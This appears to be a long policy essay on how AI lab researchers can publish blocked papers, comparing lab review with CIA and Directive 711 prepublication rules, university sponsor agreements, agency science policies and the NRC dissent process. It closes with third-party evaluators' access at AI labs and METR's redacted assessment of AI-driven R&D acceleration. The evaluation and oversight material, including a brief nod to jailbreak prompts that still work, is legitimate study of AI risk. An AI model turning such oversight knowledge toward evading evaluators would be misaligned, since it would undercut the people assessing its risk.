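How well researchers can continue blocked work after leaving depends on what the work requires. Theory requires almost nothing from the company. Testing a public model requires an account and some money. A study of urban and rural ChatGPT use requires OpenAI's records, which outsiders can't reproduce, though a survey could answer part of the question.

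Cunningham has published a lot since leaving, mostly work of the first kind. He now works at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, where he measures what AI systems can do and models how AI might speed up its own development. A few weeks after leaving, he argued in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI* (Cunningham, 2025) that the field needed more forecasts of AI's economic effects, and offered some tentative guesses.

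*LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, January 2026) examines how much more people get done when AI speeds up some of their tasks. Suppose a person spends a fifth of the day on tasks that AI makes twice as fast. If they need to keep doing the same mix of tasks, the day's work now takes nine-tenths of a day, so they get about 11 percent more done. Multiplying the share of time spent on the faster tasks, *s*, by β − 1, where β is the speedup factor, would overstate this gain as 20 percent. The gain is larger than 11 percent if they can usefully do more of the tasks that got faster.

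According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, Cunningham and a co-author later argued that people overestimate AI's productivity gains. Because the work was published, the philosopher Toby Ord could criticise its assumptions, and the economists replied that their main conclusion held under broader ones.

Press accounts don't name a particular paper of Cunningham's that OpenAI refused to release, so outsiders can't compare this work with the research the company held back or assume they are the same. OpenAI did release some of his work, including *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study he co-authored with Chatterji.

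Some researchers also have to wait before joining a competitor. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes agreements that keep some DeepMind staff out of rival companies for up to a year. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reports that six months is common and that the company keeps paying their salaries during the wait. British courts can enforce such agreements if they are reasonable, but California courts generally don't. A year is long enough for someone else to publish the same result. A university or nonprofit may not count as a rival, but that depends on the agreement's wording, which the researcher can check before accepting a job there.

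Moving to another AI company helps only if that company would publish the work. Saunders points out that Anthropic has released awkward findings about its own products, including that junior engineers who used its coding tool understood their work less well afterwards. He adds that the company is selective about other things.

### Who can use the threat of leaving

Researchers can threaten to quit, which might seem to make a right of appeal unnecessary. Companies are competing for them. Research and engineering staff grew by roughly 97 percent a year at OpenAI and 152 percent at Anthropic, compared with 27 percent at Google DeepMind, according to figures in Fortune (2026).

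The public record has no clear case in which a threat to quit got a blocked paper released. Gebru set conditions for staying, and Google ended her employment. Brundage and Cunningham left OpenAI, and neither departure is known to have loosened its rules. But the record is probably biased toward failures, because if a company gives in quietly and the researcher stays, there is no resignation letter or news story.

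A threat to resign should work best for a well-known scientist with savings and another offer, in a dispute the company doesn't care much about. It also depends on competitors behaving differently. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others had agreed to similar terms when Google signed its Pentagon contract, so someone who objected had few large AI companies to move to. If every lab blocked the same kind of paper, a researcher would gain nothing by changing jobs.

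Junior researchers need publications to get their next job, and the blocked paper may be their best work. Hiring managers elsewhere can't read it, and the researchers can't describe its results in an interview without breaching their contract. They are also easier for their current employer to replace than senior researchers are.

A researcher on a work visa who quits or loses their job may have to leave the country. In the United States, someone on an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Sponsored workers in Britain can face a similar deadline. An offer from another company that will sponsor the researcher removes much of this risk, so it is safer to have one before making any threat.

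Unvested equity, meaning shares that an employee hasn't yet earned, can make leaving very expensive. If a researcher is granted $4 million in stock that vests evenly over four years and quits after 18 months, they keep $1.5 million and lose $2.5 million. Few people would give up that much over a conference paper, and their managers know it. A rival company can offer to make up the loss, but it will do so for the researchers it most wants, who already had the most leverage.

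Even when a threat to resign works, it is a poor substitute for an appeal, because the company would be weighing how much it wants to keep the author rather than whether the paper is sound and safe to release. A star researcher could force out a careless paper, while a new graduate's correct one stayed unpublished.

Employees can reduce this inequality by bargaining together, though numbers don't guarantee success. More than 600 people signed a petition to Google's chief executive against the Pentagon contract, but the company went ahead anyway. A union would have a formal role that petitioners lack. In *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, Steinhorn (2026) reports that DeepMind's London staff will soon vote on a union that would negotiate for 1,200 people. The organisers want a right to refuse certain work on ethical grounds, especially military projects. They could also ask for a second decision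 on blocked papers, but Steinhorn doesn't list that among their demands.

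## What US government prepublication review owes an author

The US government requires people who have held certain security posts to submit their writing for clearance before they publish it. Its agencies have written rules on how long the review should take, what reviewers tell the author, and who hears an appeal. Researchers who ask an AI company for a way to appeal blocked papers can cite these rules as an example of an employer already offering one.

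The reviewers mainly look for classified information, which officials have formally designated as likely to damage national security if released. The duty to submit writing for review lasts for life. In *Edgar et al v. Coats et al* (2019), the complaint that began the main court challenge to the system, five former officials argued that it exposes millions of people to possible punishment for writing about their own government service. Lab researchers are better off in this respect, since someone who leaves OpenAI has to keep its secrets but doesn't normally have to send the company every later article.

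### The CIA's rules, step by step

The most detailed public rules are the CIA's *Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2011). A limited search found no newer version, though the CIA may have an unreleased one.

Anyone who has signed a CIA secrecy agreement must submit whatever they plan to publish about intelligence, or about any subject on which they had access to classified information. This includes novels, speeches, résumés and scholarly papers, and the CIA's current web page, *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, also lists tattoos. Writing about cooking or stamp collecting is exempt. Authors must submit a draft before showing it to an editor, co-author or outside reviewer, because someone who compared the drafts from before and after review could see what the CIA had removed.

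A board of senior officials from across the agency decides whether to permit publication. When the author is a former employee, the board may look only for classified information. It may not refuse permission "solely because the material may be embarrassing to or critical of the Agency", but it can still cut an embarrassing passage if it is also classified.

Current CIA employees face extra tests. The agency can refuse to let them publish writing that could impair their job performance, interfere with the agency's functions, or harm US foreign relations or security. Their supervisor must also agree to publication. An officer's article on a current intelligence issue could fail these tests by giving readers reason to doubt the CIA's political neutrality. In a company, that would be a reputational reason for blocking a paper.

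As a general rule, the board should finish within 30 days of receiving a draft, though long or complex work can take longer. The CIA's *Prepublication Review Information* (2018), a guidance sheet, asks authors to allow at least 30 working days, or about six weeks. Internal procedures from 2013, which the CIA released with the sheet, set targets of a few working days for short, urgent pieces, 14 days for medium-length ones and 30 days for books. The current web page gives no target and says a review may take "several weeks to months", even for a résumé.

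The board gives its decision in writing, but it doesn't always have to give reasons. If it refuses a current employee's work on one of the extra grounds, it must explain in writing how publication could create a significant risk. The regulation doesn't require a similar explanation when the board finds that a passage is classified. The guidance sheet offers authors a meeting to discuss alternatives, which may be more useful than a letter if the problem is a single sentence.

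An author who disagrees must first ask the board to reconsider, and can include new material, such as evidence that the information is already public. If the board refuses again, the author has 30 days to appeal in writing to the Associate Deputy Director, one of the agency's most senior officials. The appeal goes first to the heads of the departments that objected, who either stand by the objection or recommend a change. CIA lawyers then add a recommendation, and the Associate Deputy Director issues a written final decision. The agency promises its "best efforts" to complete the appeal within 30 days.

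This is an appeal in the strict sense, since a more senior person must decide again and can reverse the board. But the objecting departments can give their views again, and the regulation doesn't mention letting the author answer them. When board members disagree about a passage and the dispute isn't settled at a lower level, the Associate Deputy Director also makes the original decision, so an author could be appealing to the person who already ruled against them.

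An author's last resort is a federal court. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), an appeals court held that judges must decide for themselves whether the CIA properly classified the disputed passages, while deferring to the agency's explanations if they are reasoned and detailed. The CIA must therefore be ready to justify a cut to a judge, regardless of what it told the author.

Some agencies explain more clearly how a dispute can reach court. The Department of Justice's *28 CFR 17.18 Prepublication Review* covers the department's staff, including the FBI's. Reviewers must respond within 30 working days, and the Deputy Attorney General handles appeals within 15 days. An author who loses can sue or give notice that they intend to publish anyway. If they give notice, the government has 30 working days to file its own lawsuit.

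The CIA's appeal covers only what the agency calls nonofficial work, which people write as private individuals. If a CIA scientist writes a paper as part of the job, managers must approve it before the board sees it, and the regulation provides no appeal if the managers or the board reject it. Most lab papers are also written as part of the job, so the closer government parallel may be civilian agencies that employ scientists to publish. Those agencies have their own clearance rules.

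### The rules at other agencies

In July 2024 Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed Directive 711, the first policy on prepublication review for all US intelligence agencies, including the CIA. It gave each agency 180 days to make its own policy comply. *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711, Prepublication Reviews* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, reproduces the directive with a later memo.

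The Defense Department has separate instructions, which a federal appeals court summarised when it ruled on the former officials' challenge in *Timothy Edgar v. Avril Haines* (Niemeyer, 2021). The Defense column below follows that 2021 summary, so an author should check for later amendments.

| | CIA regulation (2011) | Defense Department instructions (2017 and 2019) | Directive 711 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
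| Time for a first decision | 30 days as a general rule | Authors should submit papers 10 working days ahead, and books 30 | Target of 30 business days, or 90 days for books |
| What the author learns | The decision, in writing; reasons only for some refusals to current staff | Not covered in the court's summary | Which passages may appear, need changes or must go, in one written response |
| Time to file an appeal | 30 days | Not covered in the court's summary | 60 business days |
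| Who hears the appeal | The Associate Deputy Director, with a 30-day goal | An authority inside the department | An official who didn't make the first decision, with a target of 30 business days |

The Defense Department's figures are advice to authors about when to submit, and don't commit the reviewers to finishing on time. Ten working days is also the notice Google said Gebru should have given. Both written rules put the time pressure on the author.

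Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), are part of the Defense Department, so Directive 711 covers their authors. The DIA's *PrePublication Review* page estimates that a review takes 15 to 90 business days, depending on the material, and gives authors the directive's 60 business days to appeal. A CIA author should have the same 60 days, because the directive is newer than the CIA's own regulation and applies to every intelligence agency. Appealing within the regulation's 30 days would still be safer.

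Directive 711 also requires an agency whose review runs past 30 business days to tell the author immediately, explain the delay, and send an update every four weeks. When one agency needs another's opinion, it should normally pass the draft on within 10 business days, and the second agency should try to answer within 15. The author then gets a single combined reply, so two agencies can't send conflicting lists of cuts.

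The directive requires agencies to tell the author which passages are a problem and to "document the reason" for each decision, but it doesn't say that the author gets to read that document. An author could receive a manuscript with 40 lines marked for removal and no explanation for any of them, even though the agency has the reasons on file.

Prepublication review does help authors argue back. Agencies must let them point to earlier official disclosures and, where practicable, must work with them to find unclassified wording. For instance, if reviewers object to the name of a country, the author might be able to name the region instead. This is better than the process Gebru described, in which she had no specific edits to accept or dispute.

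### How long the authors waited

The ruling in the Edgar case records how long the agencies took over four of the former officials' books:

| Author and book | Submitted | Review finished | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Immerman, *The Hidden Hand* | January 2013 | July 2013 | About six months |
| Timothy Edgar, *Beyond Snowden* | October 2016 | January 2017 | About three months |
| Mark Fallon, *Unjustifiable Means* | January 2017 | August 2017 | About seven months |
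| Melvin Goodman, *Whistleblower at the CIA* | Not stated | Not stated | Eleven months |

These are the authors' allegations, which no court has tested because the judges dismissed the case before anyone gathered evidence. The books were also hard to review because they were long and dealt directly with intelligence or national security. Goodman said the CIA typically took less than two months to review his manuscripts. A conference paper might have gone through review much faster.

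Even so, the waits were far longer than the targets. When Edgar submitted, ODNI's policy was to finish reviews within 30 calendar days "as priorities and resources allow", but Edgar's took about three times that long. Directive 711 later set a 90-day target for books, which Edgar's review would have nearly met and Goodman's and Fallon's would have missed by months.

Niemeyer's account of the case includes the authors' views of the cuts but no reasons from the reviewers. Goodman believed the CIA made all its changes to his manuscript to spare itself embarrassment. Fallon thought the same of the cuts to his book, some of which concerned material that Congress had already published in unclassified reports. Edgar and Immerman objected to cuts in passages about events after they left government.

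The authors may be right about the motives, but the cuts alone don't prove them right. Officials often refuse to let former insiders repeat what newspapers have already reported, because an insider's word can confirm a rumour, and the judges accepted that argument. Neither a reader of Fallon's book nor, perhaps, Fallon could tell whether a reviewer was worried about confirming a secret or about looking bad.

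The ruling describes an appeal by only one of the five, Immerman, and that appeal mostly succeeded. ODNI let him restore a large part of the text, and the CIA agreed that some of its cuts were unnecessary. The published book contained about 80 percent of the material the agencies had originally removed.

On appeal, agencies released most of the material that their own reviewers had first treated as too sensitive for Immerman to publish. This is only one appeal, but it should trouble a company that thinks its first reviewers rarely make mistakes. Immerman was no longer an employee, which may have made it easier for him to complain.

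Edgar accepted the cuts to *Beyond Snowden* without contesting them. He didn't want to delay the book, and he wanted to stay on good terms with reviewers he expected to need again. Lab researchers have at least as much reason to avoid a dispute, since the people who review this year's paper will probably review next year's.

Some writing never reached the reviewers. Fallon turned down invitations to write articles because he expected delays and unjustified objections. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine Corps officer, published a memoir about misogyny, racism and sexual violence in the military without submitting it, and worried that the Defense Department might punish her. Because of this deterrent effect, the courts let the case proceed to a ruling on the law, which the government had tried to prevent.

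### Why the courts allow it

US courts are normally hostile to rules that make people get official permission before they speak. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court ruled for an exhibitor who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's board of censors, which Maryland law required. The Court held that a censor must either approve a film within a short, specified time or go to court to stop it. The censor must also prove that the law allows the ban, and the court must rule promptly.

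Under a system like that, the agency bears the consequences of its own delay. If it does nothing, the speaker doesn't have to wait indefinitely or sue to get an answer.

Government employees with access to secrets get less protection because of *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's activities in Vietnam without submitting it for review. The government accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the book contained no classified information. The Supreme Court still let the government take all of Snepp's profits because he had broken a signed promise to submit his work. In a footnote, the Court called such agreements a "reasonable means" of protecting the government's compelling interest in secrecy.

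The Edgar plaintiffs sued in April 2019, arguing that the agencies' rules were vague, covered far too much writing and set no firm deadlines. A trial judge dismissed the case a year later. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland and Virginia, upheld the dismissal on June 23, 2021. Judge Paul Niemeyer wrote the opinion for a unanimous three-judge panel.

The panel applied the reasonableness test from Snepp, which is much easier for the government to pass than Freedman's requirements. It also held that the authors had largely given up their right to object when they signed their secrecy agreements.

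The panel accepted that a slow review could delay speech until only historians would be interested in it. But the agencies had target times, and the authors had pointed to only a few late books. Because they were challenging the whole system instead of particular decisions, they needed to show much more. The panel didn't decide whether any of the four reviews had taken too long, so an author could still sue over a very slow review.

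The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on May 23, 2022, according to *Edgar v. Haines*, a page by the Knight Institute, one of the two groups that brought it. The denial doesn't endorse the Fourth Circuit's ruling, and other appeals courts can still disagree with it. A limited search found no later ruling that imposes binding deadlines on prepublication review.

### Reforms since the ruling

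The House Intelligence Committee asked for a fairer and faster review process in 2016, eight years before Directive 711 appeared in 2024. In 2018 an ODNI official wrote that a policy was "forthcoming", as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported. Unredacted's *SCOTUS Refusal to Hear Prepublication Review Case* (2022) noted that ODNI still hadn't updated the rules three and a half years later.

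Jack Goldsmith and Oona Hathaway, law professors who are themselves subject to review, criticized the ODNI directive in Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*. They welcomed the delay notices but doubted that these would prevent "endless delays", because the directive does not limit how long a review can take. They also objected that it lets each agency design its own appeals process, with no common standard for deciding appeals. They were wrong to write that no appeals process had existed before. The CIA's *Agency Prepublication Review of Certain Material Prepared for Public Dissemination* (2005) already had one, and Immerman had used ODNI's.

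The directive also leaves out people whose clearances came from outside the intelligence agencies, so a former diplomat might not be covered by its time targets or appeal rights. The Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Prepublication review can’t improve while overclassification surges* criticises this gap too.

The professors objected most to the rule on what authors must submit. The directive covered anything that a "fully-informed person" might think came from classified material, and no author can know what such a person knows. Under the clarification Haines issued in January 2025, authors have to submit a piece only if they believe that an informed intelligence professional could reasonably consider it classified. In *A Step in the Right Direction for Prepublication Review* (Just Security, 2025), Goldsmith and Hathaway called this a major improvement, though they still thought the test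 vague.

They also described review as a kind of safe harbor. Under Directive 711, an intelligence agency can't take administrative action against authors for publishing what it approved. An AI company could easily offer the same protection, which would reassure a researcher who fears that an executive will later call a chart in an approved paper a leak.

Agencies seem to be adopting the directive unevenly. The Department of Energy's *DOE-IN Prepublication Review Process*, which covers its intelligence office, provides for an acknowledgement and a decision within 30 business days. The CIA's public page listed neither a deadline nor an appeal route in August 2026, though the agency may give authors those details when it acknowledges a submission.

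*CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book* (Fondacaro, 2026) reports that the CIA sent conflicting letters refusing a book. The article appeared on NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against media bias, and is weak evidence of how the CIA treats authors in general.

The directive could change. In April 2026, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* page still listed it, but with a notice that all the intelligence agencies' policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

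### What a company could copy

The government system has a stated standard, which no AI company has. A former CIA officer knows that the board is supposed to look only for classified information, and can answer an objection by showing that the government has already released the fact in question. Google's researchers had to respond to terms like "reputational" and "sensitive", which give an author little to disprove.

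The standard limits the government less than it seems to, because the government also decides what to classify, and critics have long complained that it classifies too much. But officials can classify information only if it fits a category in a presidential order, such as weapons systems or intelligence sources, and embarrassment to the government is not one of those categories.

An author can also take the decision to a judge. Few authors can afford to sue the CIA, and the Edgar case shows how much the courts defer to it. But a reviewer who knows that a judge may ask for a detailed explanation has a reason to prepare one. Nobody at Google faced that prospect over Chatterjee's paper, because his lawsuit doesn't challenge the refusal to publish it.

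A lab can't place itself under a First Amendment duty, but it can list the grounds on which its reviewers may object to a paper. It could put that list in employment contracts if it wanted a court to enforce it. Without a contract, the policy would be about as binding as Directive 711, which expressly gives authors no right to sue.

Deadlines are easier to copy, though a lab should set shorter ones. Thirty business days is six weeks, so a researcher who finishes a paper two weeks before a conference deadline could get the answer a month too late. The notice of delay may be the most useful part. It takes only one email, but someone has to admit that the review is late and explain why, which would be awkward for a reviewer who is hoping the author will give up.

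Agencies miss review targets when there are no consequences, as Goodman found. To address this, Directive 711 requires agencies to record when each draft arrived, when the author got an answer, and how any appeal ended. They send the figures to ODNI every year, and ODNI is supposed to oversee an audit of each agency at least once every five years. A lab could keep the same log in a spreadsheet. After Gebru left Google, her colleagues had to search internal review data to find out how often the company enforced its two-week rule.

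The directive bars whoever made the first decision from hearing the appeal. That rule is also worth copying, though it wouldn't have removed the conflict of interest on the committee that refused the Chatterjee group's paper.

Companies may reply that even the government doesn't always give reasons. A good argument for withholding them is that an explanation can reveal the secret. Suppose a retired officer writes a spy novel and, by guesswork, puts a listening post in a real town. If the reviewer replies that the location is classified, the author learns that the guess was right. Sometimes no single passage is secret, but a reader could combine several harmless facts to learn something that is.

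Directive 711 allows for this by requiring a full written response only where it wouldn't compromise secrets. Courts make similar allowances. In *Stillman v. CIA* (2003), a former scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory wanted to publish a book about China's nuclear programme. The appeals court told the trial judge to try to settle the dispute using the government's secret explanations before considering whether Stillman's lawyer could see the classified material. An author can therefore lose without learning why, although a judge will have read the government's reasons.

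The argument is weaker inside a company. A lab researcher usually knows the dangerous detail already because they wrote it, and is bound by the same confidentiality agreement as the reviewers. Telling the author "the prompts in Appendix B still work on our current model" reveals very little to the person who found those prompts. Explaining a block without spreading the hazard takes more care if the danger depends on another team's unreleased results. The company could still tell the author which pages are affected and show the full reasons to whoever hears the appeal.

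## Publication rights at universities, public agencies and outside evaluators

Publishing is part of the job for professors, civilian government scientists and the outside evaluators who test AI models, so they have more in common with lab researchers than CIA officers do. They can also usually find out the terms for publishing before they begin. A professor whose sponsor dislikes the results can check the contract to see how long the sponsor may delay publication.

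### What a company can ask of a university

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) set out the basic American rule in its 1940 *Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure*. The statement entitles teachers to "full freedom in research and in the publication of the results", as long as they do the rest of their job adequately. It has no legal force until a university writes it into a handbook or contract, which many have done. The AAUP can investigate a university that breaks these principles and put its administration on a public censure list.

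Companies fund much university research and often want to see the papers before publication. In its 2014 recommended principles, the AAUP accepted short delays so that a sponsor could remove its own confidential information or apply for a patent, but it did not accept a right to obstruct publication.

Universities and funders have set limits, in days, on how long publication can be delayed. Stanford's research policy allows a sponsor's review to delay a paper for a period "not to exceed 90 days". The university won't agree to any such delay if it has reason at the start to expect the sponsor to suppress the paper or impose substantive changes. In 1999 the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, advised the institutions it funds that a delay of 30 to 60 days was generally reasonable.

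Under the Accelerated Clinical Trial Agreement, a model contract that US research hospitals and drug companies use, the study team sends the sponsor its manuscript at least 30 days before submitting it to a journal. If the sponsor sees something it could patent, it can ask for up to 60 more days. It can also have its confidential information removed. If it doesn't reply within the first 30 days, the team may go ahead.

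A paper at an AI company can go unpublished because a reviewer never responds. Under the trial agreement, the authors can publish if the sponsor doesn't respond, so a sponsor that cares about the paper has to read it.

An AI company couldn't simply copy this clause, because "confidential information" covers much more at an AI company. In a drug trial, it is mostly what the sponsor supplied, such as an unpublished formula, and the contract lets the team publish what it found. AI lab employees normally have to keep everything they discover at work confidential until the company releases it, so a reviewer with the power to cut confidential information could cut the whole paper.

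US export rules give universities a reason to refuse sponsors a veto over publication. The rules exempt "fundamental research", but only if the researchers are free to publish it. A short review for patents or for the sponsor's own secrets doesn't affect the exemption, but letting the sponsor withhold approval to publish can. Without the exemption, a university might need government licences before some of its foreign students could join the project.

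The protection fails if someone signs a contract that lets the sponsor block publication. In 1987 Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, agreed to compare Synthroid, a popular thyroid drug, with three competing versions. The contract barred her from publishing without the manufacturer's written consent. She found that the drugs were equivalent, which undercut the case for paying more for Synthroid, and *JAMA*, a leading medical journal, scheduled the paper for January 1995. The manufacturer, by then called Boots, invoked the clause. University lawyers warned Dong and her coauthors that they would have to defend themselves if the company sued, and Dong withdrew the paper. It came out in April 1997, after a newspaper had reported the story and the drug's new owner had agreed to publication.

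Boots objected to how Dong ran the study, just as Google objected to Chatterjee's experiments. A sponsor with a right to comment could have sent those objections to the journal. Because Boots had a veto, other scientists had to wait more than two years to judge them.

### When a lab employee writes with a professor

A university's publication policy protects only its own staff and students, so a co-author from a lab still needs the lab's permission. If the lab and the university have signed a research agreement, its publication clause will normally cover the joint paper. Many collaborations start informally and have no such agreement, in which case each author follows their own employer's rules.

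When an employee and a professor write a paper together, the company can refuse its employee permission to publish but has no authority over the professor. "Stochastic Parrots" was published despite Google's objections for this reason. If the paper had relied on experiments with an unreleased Google model, its university authors would probably have signed a confidentiality agreement to get access, and Google could have used that agreement to block publication.

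In the United States, a co-owner of a joint work's copyright can generally let someone publish it without asking the other owners, but must share any profits. In Britain, all the owners must agree. Whatever the law, journals usually want everyone's consent, and most don't let authors leave out the name of a person who did a large part of the work. A professor whose coauthor at an AI lab has to withdraw may therefore have to cut that person's contribution as well as their name.

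This is easiest to settle before the first experiment. The professor can ask the university's contracts office for a short agreement saying that the company will review any paper within 30 days and may remove only information it supplied. Companies often sign such clauses for research they fund on campus, so the request shouldn't seem strange. A doctoral student has the most reason to insist on this agreement, because universities generally expect a thesis to be public and a blocked chapter could delay the degree.

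Researchers with posts at both a university and a lab should find out which employer's rules apply to each project. Writing a paper in a university office doesn't necessarily make it a university paper. If the experiments used the lab's computers or unreleased models, the lab has a strong claim to review the paper.

### Government scientists who publish

Scientists at civilian agencies are more like AI lab researchers than professors are, because they report to a boss and work toward their agency's mission. The agencies usually require a supervisor or technical reviewer to clear a paper before it goes to a journal.

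The modern rules grew out of disputes over political interference. In 2006 the climate scientist James Hansen said that NASA's public affairs staff were vetting his lectures and interviews. NASA's inspector general later found that the press office had marginalised or mischaracterised climate research. Within months of Hansen's complaint, NASA adopted a new policy that let scientists give personal views if they labelled them as such. NASA's regulation on public information covers material such as press releases but not papers in professional journals, so the press office can't use it to delay a paper.

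The White House science office extended part of this approach to other agencies in December 2010. Under its memo, public affairs officers may not ask or direct federal scientists to alter their findings. The same rule at Google would have covered a request from the communications department to soften a result, but not one from a lawyer.

Government scientists can sometimes publish without official approval of their conclusions by adding a disclaimer. Federal ethics regulations allow an employee who writes for a scientific journal in a private capacity to give their job title if a prominent note says that the views are not necessarily the government's. The regulations still forbid using non-public information for private purposes. A scientist could therefore publish an argument based on released data, but couldn't use a disclaimer to get around a refusal to release the data.

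A disclaimer eases the worry that readers will mistake one scientist's opinion for the agency's. AI companies have the same worry, and a disclaimer would have partly eased it for a paper such as "Stochastic Parrots," but it would not keep a paper from leaking a training method.

US copyright law doesn't protect work that federal employees produce as part of their jobs, so a federal agency that regrets releasing a paper can't use copyright to have it taken down.

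Clearance deadlines are the weak point because no single limit applies to all civilian agencies, and a promise of "timely" review gives an author little to enforce. In 2023 the White House science office published a model policy that encouraged agencies to set clear procedures for clearance and handling scientific disagreements. Many agencies rewrote their policies to match, some only in the last months of the Biden administration.

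### What survived the changes of 2025

President Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, signed on May 23, 2025, undid much of that work. It required agencies to return to the scientific-integrity policies they had on January 19, 2021, until they wrote new ones that followed the order. Improvements an agency had made to its clearance rules after that 2021 date lost their force unless the agency put them into its new policy.

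The 2010 rule about public affairs officers had a better chance of surviving because agencies had built it into their policies long before 2021. The order also says that new policies must provide for "consideration of different or dissenting viewpoints" and protect employees from efforts to deter alternative scientific opinions. As written, these requirements favour an author with an awkward result, but the order has a senior appointee chosen by the head of the agency handle alleged violations. That appointee may answer to the people who wanted the paper stopped.

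Rules that don't depend on scientific-integrity policies were safer. The disclaimer rule is part of the ethics regulations, and the Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012 is a statute, which an executive order can't repeal. The act protects federal employees who report censorship, meaning "any effort to distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". The employee must reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law or would cause a serious harm the act lists, such as gross mismanagement or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

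Under the federal act, suppressing research can be a wrong in itself. No equivalent law protects an AI researcher who reports that a company suppressed a paper, though SB 53 might apply if the suppression hid a catastrophic risk.

The federal act doesn't cover employees in jobs the government classes as policy-making. A January 2025 order revived a plan to move some career staff into that class, so government scientists should check their job classification before relying on the act. They should also check their agency's current integrity policy, because an older copy may describe rights they no longer have.

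### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has an unusually formal differing professional opinion procedure, which lets employees challenge an established agency position on technical, legal or policy grounds. The steps below follow the commission's 2015 directive. A May 2025 executive order told the NRC to reorganise and rewrite its regulations, so staff may want to check for a newer version of the directive.

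The employee first tries to resolve the matter informally with a supervisor. If that doesn't work, they submit a written statement of the agency's view, their own view, and what could happen if the agency is wrong. A programme manager checks that the dispute qualifies. A senior manager then appoints a small panel of staff to review it, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. The panel writes a report, and the director of the responsible office makes a decision and explains it to the employee.

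An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the NRC's executive director for operations, or to the commission if their office reports to it. The NRC publishes a short summary of the outcome. The employee can also ask for the full case file to be made public, and the NRC decides what it can release.

Michael Peck, the former senior resident inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant shouldn't run until its owner had resolved the question. The panel disagreed, and so did the office director in May 2014. Peck appealed, and the executive director rejected the appeal that September. The NRC then released the file, though the Associated Press had already reported the dispute in August.

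Peck lost twice in a process that took 14 months, but he got much that Chatterjee didn't, including a written answer on the merits, a say in who reviewed the case, and a public record in which other engineers could read both sides. Chatterjee would recognise one flaw in the procedure, which is that the first decision belongs to the director of an office that may have taken the disputed position, although the appeal goes to someone above that director.

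The procedure is used to decide whether the agency's position is right, not whether an employee may publish. But releasing the file can serve much the same purpose as a paper.

### The fight over what evaluators may publish

AI companies have recently had to negotiate publication terms with outsiders. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their offices. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

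In private, the companies asked for more. Reuters reported on October 13 that they feared embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having lab employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. A person familiar with past dealings said that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, details of how a company trained a model might be both a valuable secret and evidence that the model is dangerous.

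According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved past that demand. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. With new firms, it kept a right to review and approve reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

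Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that would let firms publish confidential details without the company's consent. None of the terms evaluators have since announced allows this.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would see this information and give the public their "reasoned conclusions". 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that six METR staff got nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that the company has no veto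 over METR's risk analysis. Anthropic can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

The first results came three weeks later. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to its opening notice on redactions, Anthropic could cut any non-public information. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

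That is hard to call narrow. The explanation is also equally consistent with cuts made for safety reasons and cuts made for commercial reasons, so an outsider can't tell which concern led to any particular cut.

But readers know that the cuts exist. METR had the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some cuts were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but readers can still see where the argument relies on METR's word and decide how far to trust it. When a company blocks an employee's paper, the public normally doesn't learn that the paper existed.

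METR still disagreed with the company despite the cuts. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An Anthropic employee who reached that conclusion would have no known right to publish it.

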